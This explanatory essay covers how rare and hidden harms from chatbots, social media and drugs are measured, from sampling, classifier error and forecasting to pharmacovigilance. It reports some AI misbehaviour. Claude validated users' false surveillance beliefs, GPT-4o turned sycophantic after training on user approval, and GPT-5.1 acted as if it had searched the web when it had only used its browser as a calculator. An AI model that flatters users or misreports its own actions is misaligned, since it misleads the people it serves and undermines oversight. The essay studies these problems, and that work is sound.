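The State of Tennessee's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta, the owner of Instagram, compares the same survey with the company's published figures. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. In the survey, 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying in the past week, and 8.1% said they had been its target. Tennessee argues that the public figure misled parents about how common such experiences were.

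Meta's two numbers could both be right, even if everyone used the same definition of bullying, because one is a share of views and the other is a share of people over a week. Suppose 0.055% of views show bullying and someone sees 600 posts a week, which is fewer than 90 a day. If the bullying is spread evenly, their chance of seeing at least one example that week is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)^600, or about 28%.

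Tennessee's claim that most of the bullying people saw didn't break Meta's rules is better supported, since it fits what Bejar's team had found years earlier. A parent who wants to know whether a child is likely to encounter bullying this week needs to know what share of people encounter it, regardless of its share of views. Tennessee's claims are still allegations in a lawsuit, not court findings. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that in a separate case in March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook.

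### When the user is pleased

Unlike the Instagram users in the survey, someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory does not know that they have had a bad experience, and may be grateful for the conversation. P(noticed) is then close to zero. Feedback buttons can make the problem worse, because a grateful user presses thumbs-up.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They studied what they call situational disempowerment, which has three forms. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest:

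- **Reality distortion:** the AI leads the person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the person knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the AI pressures them into adopting the view that economic needs should come first.
- **Action distortion:** the person knows the facts and their own mind, but has the AI write their public comment, and the comment doesn't express what they think.

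A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured each conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each form of distortion in the rest, from none to severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

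The team used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all rated interactions.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Realised | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
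| Value judgement | Lower, but above 0.01% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Lower, but above 0.01% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

The second and third columns show percentages of the December conversations. A realised case could come from a conversation with only moderate potential, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%.

These rates are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

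Claude most often validated false beliefs that users already held, and seldom invented them. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users came back for more confirmation, and their stories grew. OpenAI's AI judges could easily miss a user who feels vindicated.

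The approval ratings are the most important result for monitoring. Users rated conversations with any of the three forms of disempowerment potential more favourably than average, across subjects. When reality distortion actually occurred, approval stayed above average, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it is false. Most of the users who had acted on such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, even though some had lost money or ended relationships.

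Approval fell sharply where value judgement or action distortion was realised, partly because of how the researchers found these cases. They recognised many of them by the user's regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. This method misses people who sent a message that wasn't really theirs but never noticed or never mentioned it, so the low approval doesn't show that users generally complain once real damage is done.

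For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues call their counts of realised harm a likely lower bound. They examined each conversation separately, so they could miss a user who sent the message Claude drafted, regretted it two days later and never returned, or returned in a new chat that nobody connected with the old one. Some users might take years to recognise the harm, and some never will. They found no realised value judgement distortion in December, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because their method depended on users recognising the harm within the same conversation.

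False positives inflate the estimated rates. Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The user ratings are also limited because users choose whether to rate, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

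The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The problem may have been growing, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of feedback may also have changed. As models improve, fewer people have reason to press thumbs-down over a basic mistake, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the feedback even if they were no more common than before. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

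### When approval becomes the target

A provider that takes approval as a sign of benefit may train its models to seek more of it. OpenAI did this in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

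The user trial before release also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it judged the model by nearly the same measure used to train it. Any flattery that the training had added would count as an improvement.

The tests that didn't depend on users also looked good, but they measured things other than sycophancy. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it wasn't an explicit part of the hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against good scores and happy users, and it chose to launch, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

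Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It also promised several changes to how it releases models:

- Problems of personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating false things as fact) can block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
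- Some models go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.

Letting a tester's judgement block a launch is probably the most useful of these, because the testers' unease was the only warning that didn't depend on what users liked. It will help only if managers are willing to delay a popular product because an expert has a bad feeling about it, and they will be under the most commercial pressure to launch when users rate the product highly.

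Negative ratings are still useful for choosing which conversations to review. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

A more carefully built measure of preference seems to avoid some of the damage. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the preference model. It therefore didn't correct the problem, but it also didn't show the strong bias towards disempowering answers that users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest.

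### The wish to defer

Perhaps the users are right to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Patients let doctors choose a treatment, and some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority over them. A man who hates writing might ask Claude for a message to his sister, send it unchanged and be glad that he did. A classifier could flag that exchange as having potential for action distortion, but it would be rather paternalistic to insist that he is worse off.

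This reply is strongest for actions. It is much weaker for beliefs, because someone who defers to an expert about the facts wants the expert to be right. The users who asked Claude whether they were being watched wanted a true answer, or at least believed they had received one, so their approval can't count as consent to being misled. Value judgements fall in between. People ask friends and priests what is right, but they usually know something about those people's values, and few users know much about a chatbot's.

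The researchers test whether deference leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's values, and they worry most about deference without informed consent. This standard seems sensible, but a provider can't apply it to a rating. A user who is happy with the message to his sister gives it the same thumbs-up as one who will wish next month that he had written it himself. Asking users again a month later would help to distinguish these cases.

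## Rare harms

A rare harm can be hard to measure even if the provider has defined it and victims readily recognise it. If a chatbot answers a billion messages a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it gives a thousand dangerous answers a day. Someone who reads 10,000 randomly chosen answers has about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous one.

### What a study with no cases rules out

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 chatbot users for a month and none of them has a psychotic episode. If each user's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

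(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a study follows 1,000 users and finds no cases of a harm, the upper bound on the rate of that harm is 0.3%, or 3 million people among a billion users. The true number could be zero, but the study can't rule out 3 million. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, researchers would have to follow 300,000 users and find no cases.

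The month-long study by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a study of that size has about an even chance of including nobody with such signs in a given week.

The rule also assumes that the participants resemble users in general and that the researchers would recognise every case. People close to a crisis may be less likely to join a study or more likely to drop out. If so, the real bound is higher than 3/n. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

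### When most flags are false

A provider doesn't have to rely on a small study, because it can run a classifier on all of its traffic. The difficulty is then the classifier's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Take a harm that is present in 0.1% of conversations and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which sounds rather good. In 100,000 conversations:

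- 100 contain the harm, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 999.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,089 of 100,000 conversations, and only 8% of the flags are correct. A reviewer would have to read about 12 flagged conversations to find one real case. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the classifier would produce more than a million flags daily. The provider would be tempted to raise the threshold, which would cause the classifier to miss more real cases.

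The flagged rate is also about eleven times the true prevalence. A provider can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates, because the flagged rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

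In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

But the provider only has estimates of the error rates. Suppose the prevalence is still 0.1%, but the specificity is really 98.9% and the provider believes it is 99%. The classifier now flags 1.19% of conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.21%, about twice the true figure. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives a slightly negative prevalence, which is impossible. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. If the classifier catches 80% of cases instead of 90%, the estimate only falls from 0.10% to 0.09%.

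Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless conversations with reliable labels. The specificity could still change after that. For example, if a popular film about psychosis comes out, the classifier may start flagging people discussing the plot.

### OpenAI's mental health estimates

The harms whose rates OpenAI estimated in October 2025 are about as rare as the one in this example. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could significantly change such low figures, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

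OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity behind the estimates, or explain whether the company corrected for errors. Such errors matter a great deal when the estimate is as low as 0.07%, because a test with 99.93% specificity would flag that share of users even if none of them showed any sign of psychosis or mania. The estimate could also be too low, since software may misclassify some delusions as ordinary enthusiasm. Readers can reasonably treat the figures as rough orders of magnitude, but a later fall from 0.07% to 0.05% might only mean that OpenAI had changed its classifier. The company cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

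OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a larger user base of more than 900 million people a week but no new prevalence figures. In July, OpenAI researchers published rates for a related but different measure, how often ChatGPT's own replies were unsafe. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-5 model to grade replies by GPT-5.4 Thinking, drawing on about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

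| Category | Users showing signs in a week, October 2025 | Messages showing signs, October 2025 | Unsafe replies, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.0052% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.0037% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.0321% |

The user figures are higher than the message figures because one worrying message among hundreds is enough for a person to be counted. The definitions for suicide also differ, as the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure includes only explicit ones.

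The last two columns count different things, so dividing the last by the one before it doesn't show how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. For emotional reliance, the result would be 107%. A reply counts as unsafe if it encourages harmful dependency, even if the user has shown no attachment to the model. The models, months and samples differ too. The 2026 sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects they are most ashamed of.

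The 2026 rates are so low that even a tiny error rate in grading would distort them. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000, false alarms would make up more than half of the self-harm figure.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning to estimate how many conversations in the United States included a reply that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It estimates 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the public incident databases searched for the paper contained only a handful of individual cases. The estimates apply the 0.15% to every major chatbot and every month since January 2024. They also assume that 60% of the relevant conversations included such a reply until July 2025, falling to 8% by the end of that year.

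Those failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it selected because they were likely to draw bad answers. OpenAI had warned that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic, so the totals are probably too high, perhaps by a lot. Mengesha and colleagues put more weight on the trend, since a constant error in the 0.15% would affect both years equally. They found that total harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the risk per conversation fell. That decline is more believable than either total, but it still depends on the test failure rates tracking those in ordinary use.

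### Labelling a random sample

Social media platforms commonly estimate prevalence by drawing a random sample of views, having people label the content, and reporting the share that breaks the rules. Because no classifier selects the sample, it can include harmful content that every classifier missed.

Estimating prevalence from a sample works well for common problems but is imprecise for rare ones. If 0.05% of views show bullying, roughly the rate that Meta reported for Instagram, a sample of 10,000 views contains about five that do. A count of five gives a 95% confidence interval for the prevalence of roughly 0.02% to 0.12%. The platform could therefore miss a doubling in bullying from one quarter to the next.

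The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of harmful cases in the sample. To get within about 20% of the true rate, the platform needs around 100 cases. If the harm appears in one view in 2,000, that means labelling 200,000 views. If it appears in one view in a million, the platform would have to label 100 million. Labelling errors also distort the estimate. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless view in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 views will produce about ten false cases alongside the five real ones.

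AI graders make much larger samples affordable. Williams and colleagues searched their 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour as well as measuring known problems. Before searching, they calculated how common a new kind would have to be for them to detect it reliably. If a sample of that size contains no cases of a behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.0004% on its frequency. But they wanted at least ten examples of any new kind, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, with no more than a 5% chance that the sample would contain too few examples of any of them. These requirements raised the threshold to about 0.003%.

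The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, but a misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations. The calculation is also valid only if the search recognises any misbehaviour that occurs ten times in the sample, and only one real example supports this. GPT-5.1 had started using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and the researchers showed afterwards that their search would have found this before release. They describe the behaviour as relatively common, so it is weak evidence that the search would find the rarest ones.

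### Sampling where cases are likely

A provider can get more from the same number of labels by sampling unevenly. In stratified sampling, it divides the conversations into groups, labels a larger share of the groups where it expects to find harm, and then weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. The earlier classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, can supply the groups. Out of a million conversations, suppose the provider has 10,000 labelled:

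| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,890 | 989,110 |
| Real cases | 900 | 100 |
| Conversations labelled | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Real cases expected among those labelled | 83 | 1 |
| Conversations each labelled one represents | 11 | 110 |

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 14% of the true prevalence. A purely random sample of 10,000 conversations would have a standard error of 32% of the true prevalence, and would have to be five times as large to match the stratified sample. The provider also no longer needs to know the classifier's specificity, because the labels show directly how many flags are correct.

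The estimate is least reliable for the group that the classifier didn't flag. The provider expects to find one real case in its sample of that group but could easily find none or three, and each one adds 110 to the estimated total. If the classifier misses a type of harm altogether, all the cases are in this group, and the provider has to search for them at random. Stratified sampling is therefore a poor way to find a harm that the classifier can't detect, although it works well for measuring one that the classifier already partly detects.

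A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of a million. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations worth evaluating. This can find many more examples of such failures, but the provider can estimate their prevalence only if it knows how likely each conversation was to be selected. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for catastrophic failures in future versions of their own method.

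### Forecasting from small tests

Providers would prefer to learn about rare failures before release, when the new model has no traffic to sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for predicting these failures before release by measuring how close a model comes to failing.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad answer to a given question its elicitation probability. If a model answers 1,000 test questions safely, an ordinary test records no failures, even though some of the questions will have had a higher elicitation probability than others. The researchers extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest in a much larger set of questions.

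They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to follow a power law, meaning that its size shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The natural logarithm has gone from −13.8 to −9.2, two-thirds of its previous size. By applying the same factor twice more, a provider that has never seen the model fail could forecast a probability of about one in 460 for the worst question in 10,000, and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

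Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model, but the forecast is still much more informative than a test with no failures.

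Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten questions happen to be the worst. And the method assumes that test questions come from the same population as the questions users will ask. If nobody includes conversations with people in a manic state, extrapolation won't reveal how the model treats them.

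Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute when many different answers would count as harmful. They first showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

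Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, so they used importance sampling. Like stratified sampling, it samples more heavily where failures are likely and then corrects for this in the estimate. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more willing to cause harm, and collected answers from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version was 1,000 times more likely to give counted as a thousandth of a case. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

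Angell and colleagues' results also suggest that testing each request in only one form can miss harmful answers. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. With estimates from many rewordings, they could predict the worst risk among new ones fairly well. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which providers have but most outsiders don't, and they tried it only on fairly small models answering single questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that a small set of tasks gives an accurate forecast of its worst risks on a larger set. This could make forecasts more useful, although a predictable model is not necessarily safe.

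None of these methods shows how often real users will ask the dangerous questions. Williams and colleagues address this by using past ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user message, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and grade that reply. Across 60 comparisons involving three models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The forecasts did better on problems whose rates changed substantially, which are what a provider most needs to know about.

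OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its safety documentation. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially violate the harassment policy before other safeguards act, and cautions that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. Some of the errors for GPT-5.4 were large. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. For emotional reliance, they predicted 10.6 unsafe replies per 100,000, about a third of the actual rate. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

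## Extra cases of problems that are already common

Some harms have thousands of victims and still go unnoticed, because the same thing happens to many people who never used the product. Whether anyone notices depends on the background rate, which is how often the outcome would occur in the same people without the product. Suppose a product harms three of its 10,000 users. If the background rate is one in a million, three cases are 300 times as many as expected, and somebody will probably notice. If it is one in 100, about 100 users would have had the same outcome anyway, and three more cases are hard to notice.

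### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women as a sedative and for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children between 1957 and 1962, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. Many had missing or very short limbs. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* recounts that the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz heard of several such babies, some of them the children of colleagues and acquaintances, and suspected the drug because one of the mothers had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. He found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, and presented this on 18 November 1961, as Sydney University Press reports. On 16 December The Lancet published a letter in which the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported that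 one in five women who had used the drug had a severely malformed child.

The birth defect caused by thalidomide had been almost unheard of, so a few dozen cases were enough for doctors to notice a problem. West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none, which also helped identify the cause. Even so, the drug had been in use for about four years by then, and the manufacturer resisted the doctors' warnings until the popular press reported them.

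Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, came on the market in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were old enough that a heart attack was not surprising, so their doctors had little reason to blame a painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that rofecoxib users in UK records who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 years old on average.

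The evidence came from studies that compared groups of people. In 2000 a randomised trial called VIGOR found heart attacks in 0.5% of about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of a similar number on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so naproxen might have been preventing heart attacks, which was the favoured explanation at first. By 2002 a cohort study of Medicaid patients in Tennessee had suggested that high doses of rofecoxib might be dangerous, according to Relias Media's *A Modern Day Faustus*. A trial called APPROVe settled the matter in September 2004. It gave about 2,600 people either rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether the drug prevented colon polyps. The rofecoxib group had 45 cardiovascular events and the placebo group had 25. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that month.

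In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham, Campen and colleagues studied 1.4 million Californians who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers. They identified 8,143 cases of serious heart disease and compared each person with up to four others of the same age, sex and region. Rofecoxib users had 59% higher odds of serious heart disease than users of celecoxib, a rival drug. Only 68 of the 8,143 people were taking rofecoxib when they fell ill, so a doctor with a few hundred patients could not have seen the pattern.

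Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They started from 106.7 million prescriptions and assumed, based on two trials, that the standard dose doubled the risk of a heart attack and the high dose multiplied it by five. Their own data suggested that the drug raised the risk by only 34% compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers at least two months earlier. With that figure, the same calculation would give roughly 20,000 to 31,000 extra cases. The true number is very uncertain, but even the low estimate is larger than the number of children thalidomide is thought to have injured.

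Spontaneous reports were almost no help. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, went back through the World Health Organization's international collection. The first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspect arrived in late 2003, and the reports crossed the usual alert threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. By 2010 there were 2,422 such reports. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the danger was public. (European health records, which don't depend on anyone's suspicions, could have shown the association from 2000.)

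### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators rarely know how many people took a drug or how many reactions went unreported. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing a drug's reports with the reports for other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed one version for the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected reactions. It uses a table of counts:

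| | Reports of this outcome | Reports of any other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of this drug's reports that concern the outcome, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time.

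Here are two invented outcomes for a drug with 1,000 reports:

| | Rare outcome | Common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) |
| All other drugs | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 5,000 of 100,000 (5%) |
| PRR | 10 | 1.1 |
| Chi-squared | 37 | 0.5 |
| Alert | Yes | No |

The drug has about five more reports than expected in both columns. That is a tenfold excess for the rare outcome but only a 10% rise for the common one, which nobody would investigate.

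Collecting more reports doesn't fully solve this. With a hundred times as many reports in every cell, the chi-squared value for the common outcome would be 52, far beyond chance, but the ratio would still be 1.1, too low for an alert. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, gives another rule, which requires only three cases and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio with a lower bound of at least 1. That rule would detect the 10% rise in the larger collection, but it would also flag many small differences unrelated to harm, such as those caused by one company's sales staff encouraging doctors to report.

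The method works well for reactions that stand out. Evans and colleagues tried it on 15 new drugs and got 481 alerts, of which 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. But the European Medicines Agency warns that the absence of an alert doesn't rule out a link. If rofecoxib had increased the share of reports about heart attacks by 59%, the ratio would have stayed below the 2 needed for an alert.

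### No such table for AI

AI companies and regulators can't yet fill in even this table, because it requires gathering reports about many products in one place and labeling each with a product and an outcome. Complaints about chatbots are scattered across company support desks, lawsuits and newspapers. Mengesha and colleagues searched one public collection for cases in 2025 where a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the 12 entries that fully matched, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Counting each entry as one report would be misleading, because an entry about one death would count the same as an entry about a company's statistics.

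It also isn't obvious which products belong in the row for other products. If every chatbot carried the same risk, comparing each with the rest would give a ratio of about 1. Comparing chatbots with spreadsheets would produce an alert for suicide even if chatbots were harmless, because people talk to chatbots about their feelings.

Without the table, researchers need actual rates, which they can't calculate without knowing the exposure, meaning how many people could have been harmed or how many uses could have led to harm. Mengesha and colleagues say that this is rarely public for AI. They estimated exposure for suicidal conversations using ChatGPT's user numbers, shares of web traffic and OpenAI's 0.15% figure. For context, they also cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, but the survey doesn't show how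 many of them talked about suicide.

### A hypothetical billion users

Suicide shows what this means in practice. The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of what chatbots do.

Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and that without chatbots 9 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. Then 90,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, there would be 4,500 more deaths each year.

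Random variation would not hide an increase of that size. When deaths occur independently, a yearly count typically varies by about its square root, which here is 300, and the extra 4,500 deaths are 15 times that. A smaller study could easily miss the effect, though. Among a million users, 90 deaths would be expected, give or take about 9, and the effect would add four or five. A study would need around 18 million users for the increase to be even twice the random variation.

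The more serious obstacle is that providers don't know which users have died. A user who dies stops sending messages, but so does one who switches to a competitor. Death certificates don't record chatbot use, and a provider that has only an email address can't easily match an account to a certificate. Even close relatives may not know what the person told the chatbot. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend.

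Even complete death records would not remove confounding, which arises when users differ from non-users in ways that affect the outcome. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. Researchers who simply compared users with non-users would then attribute to chatbots some deaths that would have happened anyway. If users are instead wealthier or have more friends than non-users, the same comparison could understate the harm. To detect a 5% effect, researchers would have to know the users' background rate to well within 5%. If the true rate without chatbots were 8.55 per 100,000 and researchers assumed it was 9, they would miss a real 5% increase, because it would raise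 the rate to about 9.

Comparing the same country before and after chatbots arrived avoids some of these problems but creates others. The US suicide rate rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), or about 1.8% a year on average. If a third of the population used chatbots and their risk rose by 5%, the national rate would rise by about 1.7%, roughly as much as in an average year of that period. Other things also changed around the time ChatGPT launched in 2022. That July, the United States introduced a short number for its suicide hotline, 988, and suicides among young adults have since fallen. Someone who looked only at the dates could attribute that fall to chatbots. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that suicides fell most in the states where use of the hotline grew most, though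 the hotline may not explain all of the drop.

No one could identify the extra deaths individually, either. In the hypothetical, chatbots account for 4,500 of 94,500 deaths, or one in 21. Many of the other 90,000 people may also have talked to a chatbot about dying, since over a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A transcript can't show with any certainty what a person would have done without the chatbot, though it can show that the chatbot behaved terribly, and a court may reasonably hold the company responsible for that.

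### Deaths that chatbots may prevent

There are decent reasons to think that chatbots sometimes save lives too. They are available at any hour, and people tell them things that they tell nobody else. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* notes that the shortage of mental health clinicians in the United States is worst where suicide is most common. Without a chatbot, many people would get no help at all. Computer programs that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy reduced anxiety and depression in 22 randomised trials, but those programs were structured courses, which are quite different from an open-ended chatbot that agrees with its users.

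A death that a chatbot prevented is even harder to identify than one it caused, because there is no body, inquest or lawsuit. Some users say that a chatbot saved their life, but they can't know what would have happened otherwise any better than a bereaved family can. Newspapers and courts will therefore tend to record only the deaths that chatbots cause.

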